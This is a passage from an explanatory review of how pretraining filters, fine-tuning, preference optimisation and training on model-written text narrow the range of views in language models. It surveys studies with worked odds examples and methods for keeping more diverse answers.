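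After post-training, renewable energy became more prominent, while social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less so. In one comparison, the response from a base version of Gemma 2 called for a transformation of society that treats climate change as a matter of justice. The post-trained version's response recommended a rapid move to renewable energy together with carbon capture.

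Peter and colleagues report that renewable energy became about 44.7 times more likely to appear, but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the probability that a reply mentions a topic divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its replies, the odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 44.7 would give a probability of 83%, about eight times as high. The figure also compares large post-trained models with smaller base models, so it combines the effects of training and size.

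Asking for the best concrete solution in a single sentence encourages a narrow answer, since a person might reasonably choose renewable energy every time. The post-trained replies were also more concise, which left less room for a second idea. The results are therefore good evidence that the models' default answers changed, but they do not show that the models can no longer discuss economic reform when asked.

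Newer commercial models did not follow the pattern on every topic. Claude Haiku, Llama 4, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often than the earlier post-trained models did, but they mentioned alternative economic systems and social or political approaches even less often. There were no base versions to compare them with, so it is unclear whether post-training caused these differences.

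The researchers repeated the comparison with questions about poverty and homelessness. The average distance between key terms fell from 0.71 in the base models to 0.59 in the large post-trained ones. Retraining for workers and universal basic income became more common, while reforms of pensions and of landlords' conduct became rarer. Peter and colleagues interpret the climate results as a preference for technical fixes over social change. That interpretation fits the poverty results less well, because universal basic income would be a major economic reform. Familiarity may explain both sets of results better, since renewable energy and basic income are widely discussed answers to the questions, but the study did not test this.

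### Dialects, languages and countries in earlier models

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, made an early comparison of outputs at successive training stages. They tested nine models from 2023, all built on Llama 2 or Mistral with 7 billion parameters. For three of the four finished assistants, they also had the version between fine-tuning and preference optimisation, so they could measure the effects of the two stages separately. These models are now old, but the study also examined whether training helps some users more than others, which diversity scores don't measure.

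For dialects, the researchers used transcripts of a guessing game with players from the United States, India and Nigeria. One player described a secret word, and the model had to guess it. The base models were right only about 5% to 8% of the time, and their accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between dialects. After post-training, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

Most of the gap opened during fine-tuning. When one developer fine-tuned Mistral, accuracy rose by 29.3 points on American transcripts, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Another version of Mistral improved by 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points. Preference optimisation changed much less. The base models could hardly play the game in any of the dialects, so the small gap at the start doesn't show that pretraining served them equally.

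The results for languages were more encouraging. Post-training improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, with no significant drops. On a second test, which required models to find an answer in a passage, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

Ryan and colleagues trace the difference to the fine-tuning data. Tülu's developers aimed for an English assistant, but 13.1% of their examples were in other languages. Zephyr's data were 99.9% English. In Bengali, all four finished assistants did worse at finding answers, and only 71 of Tülu's roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali. The released models also differ in other ways, so these comparisons suggest a cause but don't isolate it.

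For opinions, the researchers used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that respondents in all seven countries had answered. After post-training, every model's similarity to Americans had risen relative to its similarity to people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', while Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. There was no clear shift relative to people in Germany, Australia and Brazil. A model could show a relative shift toward Americans even if its answers had moved away from every population's, as long as they moved less far from Americans'.

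The researchers also gave Starling's reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in 181 countries as answers. Its average ranking closely matched Americans' ratings of countries in a Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll (1 is a perfect match). A language model trained with these rewards would probably adopt the same ranking.

Starling's ranking of countries stayed close to that of the Mistral base model and had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that few questions about countries came up during preference optimisation, so the reward model's bias had little chance to affect Starling's answers. A biased reward model is therefore not enough to predict a biased language model, because the training prompts must also cover the subject of the bias.

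### Where the results agree and differ

The studies that separate the stages find the largest changes between pretraining and the end of supervised fine-tuning. During this period, the cultural share of the data drops, both Olmo assistants lose most of their variety on PRISM prompts, and the gap between English dialects appears. This is partly because models also learn to answer questions at this stage, so any comparison with a base model measures changes in both format and content.

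The evidence on later stages is less consistent. UltraFeedback has a larger share of cultural content than Dolci, yet DPO on other preference data made both Olmo assistants' replies less varied on average. Reasoning data contain almost no cultural content, but reinforcement learning on mostly technical tasks slightly increased the average diversity of Think's replies.

The work of Sahu and colleagues overlaps with that of Karouzos and colleagues at one stage, because the Olmo team used the Dolci Instruct SFT dataset to fine-tune Instruct. Only 12% of the dataset's tagged prompts are cultural, but training the fine-tuned Think model on it raised the model's diversity on PRISM from about 25% of the base model's level to 35%. The share of cultural prompts is evidently a poor guide to the resulting model's diversity. The variety of the example answers may matter more, but the tags did not cover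 those.

The studies also disagree about whose views lose ground. Ryan and colleagues found that performance improved in most languages while opinions shifted relatively towards American ones, so the same training can help a Nigerian user understand a text but represent her opinions less well. Peter and colleagues found that nuclear power became rarer in one group of models and was common in another, so models can all become narrower without settling on the same views. The climate study included Olmo 3 among its eight model families but sampled only its base and finished versions. It therefore doesn't show whether Olmo's political and economic solutions disappeared during fine-tuning, when its replies lost most of their variety, or later.

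## Whether losses compound, within one model and from one model to the next

Each training stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced, so we might expect losses of diversity to compound. This could mean three things. If losses add up, each stage removes a fixed amount of variety. If they multiply, each stage removes a fixed share of the variety that remains. If they enlarge one another, a stage removes a larger share from a model that an earlier stage has already narrowed.

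### An example with odds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of web pages about ageing parents favour moving in together and 20% favour living apart, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Filters remove a larger share of the minority's pages and multiply the odds by 1.5. Fine-tuning on example answers doubles the odds. Preference optimisation then multiplies them by 7.4, as it would if 55% of judges sided with the majority and β were 10.

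| After | Odds | Minority's share | Effective number of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 4:1 | 20% | 1.65 |
| Filtering | 6:1 | 14% | 1.51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12:1 | 8% | 1.31 |
| Preference optimisation | 89:1 | 1% | 1.06 |

The minority's share falls by six or seven percentage points at every step. These losses add up when measured in percentage points but multiply when measured in odds, so any claim about compounding needs to include the measure used.

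In theory, preference optimisation multiplies the starting odds, but supervised fine-tuning on a large dataset tends to replace them with the odds in its examples. If thousands of example answers split evenly between the two views, fine-tuning would bring the odds back to about 1 to 1 whatever the filters had done, and the final odds would be about 7 to 1.

An early loss can enlarge a later one when developers sample candidate answers from the model they are training. If a minority view appears in 20% of the model's answers, 36% of randomly drawn pairs include it at least once. If its share falls to 8%, only 15% of pairs do. Even if many judges prefer that view, they then have fewer chances to choose it.

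### What the Olmo 3 figures suggest

The stage-by-stage figures that Karouzos and colleagues collected for Olmo 3 allow a rough test of how losses combine. DPO took Instruct from 62% of the base model's diversity to 39%, keeping about 63% of what remained. It took Think from 38% to 34%, keeping about 89%. If DPO always kept 63%, Think would have ended at 24%, and if it always removed 23 percentage points, Think would have ended at 15%. On this measure, the stages remove neither a fixed amount of diversity nor a fixed share of what remains.

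The figures are also evidence against the idea that one loss enlarges the next. Think was less diverse than Instruct before DPO, yet it lost a smaller share of its diversity in that stage. The same thing happened in reinforcement learning, which raised Think's diversity by about 12% from its level before that stage and lowered Instruct's by about 13%. On the PRISM prompts, which are the most relevant to values, DPO preserved 88% of Think's diversity and 69% of Instruct's.

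Karouzos and colleagues suggest that preference training changes little in a model that has already narrowed, because both answers in a pair are close to what the model would generate anyway. This is plausible for pairs sampled from the model itself, but many of Olmo's pairs came from other models, whose answers may not have resembled Think's.

An early loss is also partly reversible. Fine-tuning the narrowed Think model on Instruct's broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity across the 15 tasks. On PRISM, it restored only 13% of what Think's fine-tuning had removed, and DPO then reversed the whole gain.

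These comparisons have several weaknesses. The DPO data differed as well as the starting model, so the starting model may not explain the results. The two routes share a first stage, and retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own. All the models come from one base model with 7 billion parameters.

Losses could multiply from stage to stage without the distance measure showing it. Even sixteen rewordings of a single answer have some distance between them, and no stage is likely to remove all of it. If this minimum were 33% of the base model's average distance, DPO would have taken Instruct from 29 points above it to 6, and Think from 5 to 1. It would have kept about a fifth in both cases, as expected if its proportional effect didn't depend on earlier losses. The 33% is hypothetical and small changes to it alter the result, but the original figures don't rule it out.

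Both routes ended with similar amounts of diversity, although they lost it at different stages. An early loss therefore seems to have had little effect on the final amount, but it could still have affected which views survived.

### Reward models that keep their base model's values

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, whose leanings can carry over into the scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for this in ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*). They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals), such as "success" and "freedom", and with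 communion (relationships), such as "love" and "family".

Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than reward models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma-based models.

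The underlying language models differed in the same way. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both before and after instruction tuning.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings to rule out differences in the preference data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In other runs, which used 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset, the gap was smaller when there was more data. About 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to offset the difference, and PRISM contains only about 27,000.

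Training on 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two families. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

The tests mostly used single words and tracked only two kinds of value through training. The experiments also used a training method that limits how much a model can change, so full training might weaken the inherited leaning faster.

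Losses could compound if the starting model and the reward model inherit the same leaning, because the result of preference optimisation depends on both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model names freedom rather than love at odds of 3 to 2. If the reward model is neutral, the odds stay at 3 to 2. If the reward model comes from the same base model and has inherited a reward gap of 0.1 in favour of freedom, the odds rise to about 4 to 1 at β = 10. A base model with a stronger leaning would probably pass on a larger gap. Christian and colleagues did not train language models with their reward models, so the effect on language models remains a prediction.

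Ryan and colleagues found that the Starling reward model's strong preferences among countries barely affected the language model trained with it. A preference for freedom over love might also have little effect if few training prompts concerned either. But freedom and family are relevant to many more requests than the ranking of countries, including most requests for personal advice, so that preference would have more opportunities to affect the model.

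In Ryan and colleagues' tests, models built on the same base model, either Llama 2 or Mistral, ranked countries similarly despite their different post-training. This is evidence that a base model's views can persist through later stages, as views set in supervised fine-tuning often do, but persistence alone doesn't mean that losses compound.

### Model-written text as training data

A finished model's answers can become training data for another model. Developers may generate them for this purpose, or a web crawl may collect pages that a model wrote. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that models had generated roughly 30% of the content on the internet by 2025.

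Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described model collapse, which can happen when each model learns only from its predecessor's output. Rare content disappears first, and later models become increasingly repetitive.

A view can disappear from one model to the next by chance alone. Suppose that 1% of the texts on some subject express a certain view, and that a model that has learned this share exactly writes 100 new texts on the subject. There is a 37% chance that none of them expresses the view. If none does, a model trained only on those texts can't learn the view from them, and neither can any model that follows. With a million new texts, the view would almost certainly survive. The risk depends on the number of texts about the particular subject, so a custom described on a few dozen pages is at risk even in an enormous corpus.

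In the simplest mathematical version, each generation draws samples from the previous generation's bell curve and fits a new curve to them. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that the variance eventually shrinks to zero. For language models, *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines "total collapse" as the point where all the probability is on a single token.

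Sampling at a low temperature can speed this up. Suppose a single token expresses each view and every model learns its data perfectly. At a temperature of 0.6, odds of 4 to 1 in favor of one view over another become 10 to 1 in the first generation, 47 to 1 in the second and about 610 to 1 in the third. The odds grow by a factor of 2.5, then 4.7, then 13, so in this case each loss makes the next one larger.

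### Replacing old text or adding to it

Human writing remains available after models generate new text, so developers can keep training on it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with about 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a collection of the same size for training the next model from scratch.

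When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation of models was worse than the last at predicting stories from the original collection. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, predictions stayed as good or improved. The larger amount of text explained only part of this difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the training set grew at the same rate but contained only model-written stories.

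Gerstgrasser and colleagues call the original TinyStories text real data, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. Their experiment shows that keeping the original text preserves its content, which may not be very diverse.

Their test with photographs of faces also shows that a model can preserve the main features of its data while losing minor ones. When they kept the old images, the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. A rare family custom in a text corpus is more like one of these minor features, so it may be lost in the same way.

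When data accumulate, the share of the bell curve's variance that should survive depends on the number of samples per generation. It is 98% with 100 samples and 84% with 10, by the formula that Qiao and colleagues give. They also prove that the variance still falls towards zero if developers keep only the new samples closest to some target. This happens even though the original data remain, because the selected samples make up more and more of the total.

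Qiao and colleagues focus on institutions such as hospitals and banks, which may check synthetic records against their own unrepresentative ones. But a developer who keeps only the model-written pages that most resemble an encyclopaedia makes a similar selection. The proof assumes a single target, so it doesn't apply to a filter that deliberately keeps several kinds of text. It also assumes endless rounds of selection. Variety declines quickly at first and then gradually, and a few rounds would leave some of the original variety.

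### Who loses first

Jarvis and colleagues argue that collapse would harm small languages and marginalised communities most. Text from these groups is already rare, so model-written text can easily exceed it. Collecting more is expensive, which tempts developers to fill the gap with synthetic text. Filters meant to remove machine-written pages may also remove unusual human writing. Jarvis and colleagues base this argument on known mechanisms and did not test it experimentally. They also draw a more hopeful comparison with artificial languages, which can become more regular and easier to learn as people pass them from one learner to the next, although they can also lose distinctions.

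*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether repeated training strengthens stereotypes. The researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and biographies of people in 28 occupations. In each of five rounds, the model completed human-written biographies from their first 30 tokens, and the researchers trained it on the results. They measured how unequally the model recognised the occupations of men and women, with 0 meaning no difference.

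The gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men, so training strengthened existing associations. When the researchers restarted each round from the same earlier model, the gap still reached 17.9. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come through the text rather than through repeated changes to one model.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. Their figures support this mainly for the first round, when the gap rose to 15.8 while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed at about 42%. When the gap peaked at 20.4, accuracy had fallen to 34%. They also note that perplexity improved throughout, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement mostly shows that model-written biographies are easy to predict.

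The outcome also depended on how the model generated the text. In another version, the model wrote each biography after reading three human examples. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth, when the model's accuracy on MMLU was no better than guessing. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites evidence that synthetic text may at best pass biases on without magnifying them. Results with and without magnification are compatible if magnification depends on the prompts and sampling settings.

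Some losses may not show up in simple counts of words. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports that training models on their own text amplifies surface features of style while complex sentence structures disappear. The models it tested were small and old, including GPT-2, so it's unclear how far this applies to current ones.

### Shared teachers

Fine-tuning on another model's answers passes on that model's views more directly than the web does. Suppose the model with odds of 89 to 1 in the earlier example writes all the fine-tuning answers for a new model. The new model learns roughly the same odds, and if its developers then apply the same preference optimisation, the odds rise to about 660 to 1. If people who split 4 to 1 wrote half of the answers instead, the odds would be about 8.5 to 1 after fine-tuning and about 63 to 1 after preference optimisation.

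When several developers use the same teacher, their models also become more like one another. A woman who doubts one assistant's advice about her mother may ask a second assistant and take its agreement as confirmation, although both learned the advice from the same teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that training on synthetic text from a few sources instead of many makes a model more fragile. Using more teachers does not always mean using more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues describe Think's two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, as having related training lineages.

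The available comparisons don't show that newer models are clearly less diverse than older ones, which they should be if such losses had built up steadily since 2022. Wright and colleagues found that the diversity of models' factual claims had risen in every family except Qwen. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, newer models repeated themselves about as much as older ones. These results are hard to reconcile with a rapid, general collapse, though longer answers and better knowledge could hide the loss of some views.

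### AI editing and human writing

Keeping human text in the training data helps less if people's own writing becomes more uniform. In their review of homogenisation, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani describe a feedback loop in which people absorb a model's habits of expression and reasoning, and their writing then spreads those habits.

Some evidence supports the first part of this loop. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) tracked how much the complexity of writing varied from text to text in about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts. The variation declined in all three groups after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It had already been falling in the abstracts, but it fell faster after the release.

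The share of texts that seemed to be AI-written helped predict later variation on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news. These are correlations, and the mix of writers and subjects could also have changed.

The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT. They report that variation in complexity fell by 21% to 50%. The main comparison covers 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text, and the fall was statistically significant in ten of them. In one of the other two, variation rose by 23%, though this could have been chance.

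They conclude that the texts kept their meaning, because 87% of the rewritten versions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. High similarity is weak evidence that the writers' views survived, since embeddings place a statement and its denial close together.

Rewriting also made writers' traits harder to identify. Software trained on the originals became about six percentage points less accurate at identifying traits such as age, personality and political affiliation. Its errors were skewed. For example, it more often labelled Republicans as Democrats and assigned writers to older age groups. These errors don't show that the rewritten texts took different political positions, because the software may have been responding to style. But a model trained on polished text would get a less accurate picture of how different groups write.

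Text from before 2022 is unaffected, so keeping it still protects the customs and opinions people had written about by then. But it doesn't contain those that people first write about with an AI system's help.

It is less clear that retraining models on such writing makes people's styles converge further. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model in which each writer has a preferred style and moves part of the way towards the style of a shared AI system.

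Suppose one writer would naturally use a certain expression in 10% of her sentences and another in 50% of his, and each moves halfway towards the system's rate. If the system always uses the expression in 80% of sentences, the writers end up at 45% and 65%. If developers keep retraining the system on both writers' text, it settles at 30%, and the writers end up at 20% and 40%. The gap between the writers falls from 40 points to 20 in both cases, so retraining changes the style they move towards without bringing them any closer together.

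The result assumes that the system influences both writers equally, that it learns their habits perfectly and that their own preferences never change. With a single shared system, further loss depends largely on whether people come to prefer what they have got used to. If 20% and 40% became the two writers' natural habits, another round would halve the gap again, to 10 points. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that personalised systems, which learn partly from each user's own writing, can preserve differences between writers.

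## Keeping more views in the data and the training objective

Developers who want a model to keep more views must first decide which views should appear, how often, and who gets to choose, because a training method only implements those decisions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several rules for combining people's preferences: weighting views by their share of the population, weighting them equally, looking for consensus, protecting the worst-off group, or leaving the choice to each user. Each rule reflects a different moral priority.

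The rules can give different answers even to a simple question. Suppose 60% of a city's residents come from families where adult children move in with ageing parents, and 40% from families where they live apart. A model that follows population shares recommends moving in 60% of the time, and one that weights the two customs equally recommends it half the time. A model designed to find consensus might always recommend living nearby, which is neither group's first choice.

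### Which target, and what is wrong with it

The most literal target is a population's actual distribution of opinions. The best argument for it is that many questions have no clear majority answer to use as a default. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that in 56.8% of the combinations of question and country in GlobalOpinionQA's survey data, no answer had more than 60% support. In those cases, a model that always gives the same answer leaves out the views of at least 40% of respondents.

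Besides the difficulty of choosing a population, *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) points out that opinions change over time and often reflect existing inequalities. For example, suppose 70% of a country's respondents think that when a parent needs care, a daughter should give up her job before a son does. A model that matches this population would tell most daughters who ask for advice that they should give up their jobs.

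*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to the random sampling itself. If 10% of people believe that the Earth is flat, a model that matches the population's beliefs will confidently say it is flat in about 10% of conversations. Random sampling is also a problem when every opinion is legitimate, because each user sees only one opinion and has no sign that others exist.

A model could instead include every reasonable view in each reply. This shows users the alternatives but makes replies longer. Indicating how common each view is and how good the evidence for it is can reduce the risk of false balance. However, attributing views to groups risks stereotyping them. For example, "Asian families prefer to live together" poorly describes countries whose residents disagree widely about family life.

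Developers also have to exclude views that are false or dangerous. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that they report what they exclude, who set the limit and whether it suppresses some populations' views more than others. It adds that in high-stakes uses, the people or institutions affected may need to justify the rule, and that good predictive performance is not a sufficient reason to adopt it.

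The remaining option is a narrow default that users can override. This suits developers best, because a company responsible for its assistant's advice needs to know what the next user will see. Dierking and colleagues point out that if a model were perfectly steerable, many alignment problems would reduce to giving it the right context. But overriding a default takes effort and some knowledge of the alternatives, and only users whose views differ from the default have to make that effort. Training towards the default can also make it harder to override, so a developer who chooses this target should test steerability throughout training.

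When someone asks for personal advice, an adjustable default or a reply that describes several options seems better than an answer drawn at random from a survey. Most of the methods below were designed for only one of these targets.

### Adding cultural examples

The most direct remedy for missing content is to ask people in many places to write it, which is how the Aya dataset was made. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes another useful dataset, Moral Stories, which gives each moral dilemma more than one ending.

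Community-written data is slow to produce, though. In the tagged samples, Aya contains about 91,000 cultural prompts. Dolci, the Olmo team's fine-tuning dataset, contains about 182,000, simply because it is much larger. A developer might therefore hope to get similar results by selecting the cultural prompts from a large existing dataset.

Sahu and colleagues tested this with Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages, which gave 3.1 million examples, and kept the 15% that their tagging model marked as cultural. They then fine-tuned a finished version of Tiny Aya on this subset.

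In a second experiment, the researchers started from the base version, used all 3.1 million examples, and added the tags to the text as markers. They put the markers at the end of each prompt and at the start of its answer. For half the examples, they removed all the markers from the prompt so the model would learn to produce them itself. They also dropped about half of the individual markers at random. The control was the same base model fine-tuned on the same examples without markers.

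The table shows how each method changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with its own starting model or control:

| Test | Subject | Cultural subset only | All examples with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Social norms | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD | Cultural knowledge | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| MGSM | School mathematics | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| GlobalMMLU | General knowledge | −1.6 | +2.3 |

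Training on the cultural subset made the model worse at mathematics and brought almost no cultural benefit. Sahu and colleagues note that other teams have had more success with data that people deliberately wrote or chose for its cultural content. Their subset was also less varied than its 474,800 examples suggest, because only about 7,500 were English prompts (15% of 50,000) and the rest were translations.

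The markers worked better and did not reduce performance in mathematics. They raised the NormAd score to 73.4%, above the 70.8% of the finished Tiny Aya model, which had much better fine-tuning data. On BBQ, the model with markers scored only 47.3%, compared with 67.0% for the finished model. The markers recorded subject, place, task and language as well as culture, so the gains may not have come from the cultural markers.

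None of these tests measures how many views a model expresses. A model could learn how people in Seoul greet an older relative and still tell every user to set boundaries with their parents. The marker method therefore addresses missing knowledge and perhaps steerability, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents default collapse.

### Fine-tuning on many answers to the same question

Ordinary fine-tuning data give one answer per prompt, which encourages a model to become certain. *Spectrum Tuning*, by Sorensen and colleagues, replaces these data with collections of answers that vary naturally. Its data cover more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, individuals' ratings of chatbots, poems in a given form and random draws from probability distributions.

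Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by many outputs from the same source in random order. For instance, it might describe a survey and then give one respondent's answers. The loss covers only the outputs. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible outputs. For later outputs, it does best by using the earlier ones to narrow its predictions. Training therefore teaches the model both to cover a range of answers and to adapt to a particular person. Training makes only one pass through the data, because repeated passes would make the model overconfident.

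The researchers applied this to base versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and tested them on sources that were not in the training data. On GlobalOpinionQA, they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance used in other studies, between each model's answers and those of real respondents. Lower is better:

| Model | Base | Ordinary assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
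| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, models trained with Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. This improvement is small. More importantly, the tuned models learned to follow a task description without the large loss of fit seen in ordinary assistants. They put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for the base models.

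The tuned models correctly predicted individual World Values Survey respondents' answers 42% to 44% of the time, about 2 to 4 percentage points above the ordinary assistants. The gain in steerability is modest, but it was measured on real people's answers to real survey questions.

The method also helped with tasks that have many correct answers. In 100 attempts at each task, guided only by a description, the tuned Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with about 6 for the ordinary assistant.

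The main drawback is that the tuned models are not good assistants. On standard tests of ability, they performed about as well as base models and generally worse than ordinary assistants. They also often ignored instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the goals of this tuning and of building a good assistant may conflict so much that developers will need separate models for them.

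In a less prominent experiment, the researchers started from ordinary assistants instead of base models. The average divergence across their tests fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as with base models. Post-training had therefore not permanently removed the models' ability to match varied distributions. It is unclear how useful these models remained as assistants.

Training on survey answers doesn't guarantee that a model will express diverse views. Skobelev and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning brought within-group agreement close to human levels, but Zhang, Xu and Zhang found that it made personas from different countries more alike. Developers should therefore check variation both within countries and between them.

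### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, distinguish what a reply is about from how the model writes it. They argue that fine-tuning should change the writing but often changes the choice of content too. In their tests of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, stories became more varied as base models got larger, but less varied as assistants got larger.

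The method begins in pretraining. A language model reads each passage and writes short tags for its topic, setting, people, actions and so on. These tags go in front of the passage, and the new model learns to predict both. During fine-tuning, the example answers also carry tags, but the loss excludes them, so the model learns to write a good answer for a given set of tags without learning to prefer the tags common in the fine-tuning data. When a user sends a request, the model first generates tags and then writes a reply to fit them.

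The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and prompted them for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, including the setting, the main character's name and the cultural context. The average entropy of these labels was 8.56 for the largest ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the tags. The method therefore closed about 85% of the gap between the base model and the ordinary fine-tuned model.

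It also made the models less dependent on varied fine-tuning data. When the fine-tuning stories were restricted to 5, 14 or 48 topics, the ordinary models' range of topics closely followed that of the data, while the tagged models' range changed much less.

Tagging reduced measured ability only slightly. The largest tagged model averaged 62.3% on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary one, and the gap was at most about 1.4 points at the smaller sizes. The practical drawback is greater, because a 30-billion-parameter model has to annotate the pretraining text. In the experiments, the tags also replaced some of that text. Using the method only in fine-tuning left diversity close to the ordinary level, so developers can't add it later.

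In one example, the ordinary model wrote about a girl named Alice. The tagged model generated tags for Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein, then began a story about a young woman called Amira, but soon named the couple Mir Hussein and Abbey. The tagged story's setting is less predictable, but that doesn't mean the story expresses a different view of, for example, family duty.

Springer and colleagues recommend tags for whatever choices the developer wants to vary. In principle, one tag could record the advice a text gives, so that a model would sometimes choose "live together" and sometimes "live nearby" before it started writing. They did not test this. The target would be the mixture of views in the model's pretraining text, so earlier filtering would still affect its answers.

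### Rewards for separate groups

Preference training usually fits one reward model to all the judges' preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues instead propose an algorithm that learns several, alternating between estimating which judges have similar preferences and fitting a reward model to each group. The groups therefore don't have to be defined by nationality. Their max-min approach then trains the language model to maximise the average reward of whichever group is worst off.

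Max-min training protects minorities but doesn't necessarily preserve variety. Suppose one group scores moving in at 2.2 and living apart at 0, while the other group does the reverse. With only these two answers and no KL penalty, the max-min model recommends each half the time, whatever the groups' sizes, and each group gets an average of 1.1. Now suppose there is a third answer, living nearby, which both groups score at 1.5. The max-min model then recommends living nearby every time, because that gives each group 1.5. That may be a sensible compromise, but users would never see the answer that either group likes best.

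The rule also requires scores that are comparable across groups, and judges' choices don't show whether a score of 1.5 is worth as much for one group as for another. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training and using several reward models takes a lot of compute. It proposes an alternative that needs less compute, but both problems are a reasonable concern for any developer with many groups to serve.

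In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) try to preserve disagreement within a group. Their model first produces a marker for a degree of agreement, such as "very bad" or "somewhat good", and then writes a reply that expresses it. One part of the loss moves the marker probabilities towards the shares of survey respondents who hold each view. The other part is ordinary DPO, except that each comparison applies only after a particular marker, so a supporter's preference and an opponent's no longer pull the same probability in opposite directions.

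The researchers built training conversations from GlobalOpinionQA questions, with GPT-3.5 writing the text, and trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. For Pythia-2.8B, the larger of their two base models, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey answers was:

| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Yao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
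| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO made the fit much worse, as the theory of small majorities predicts, while the new method improved it over fine-tuning alone. But these distances describe the markers, not the text of the replies. GPT-4o found that the text expressed the opinion named by the model's chosen marker in only 57% to 59% of the new method's replies, compared with 39% to 47% of DPO's.

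Both models were small and old even in 2024, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a separate model for each group. It also needs data that label the opinion behind each answer, and PRISM and Community Alignment lack those labels. Still, it is one of the few methods that researchers have tested directly on opinions from different countries.

### Rewards for being different

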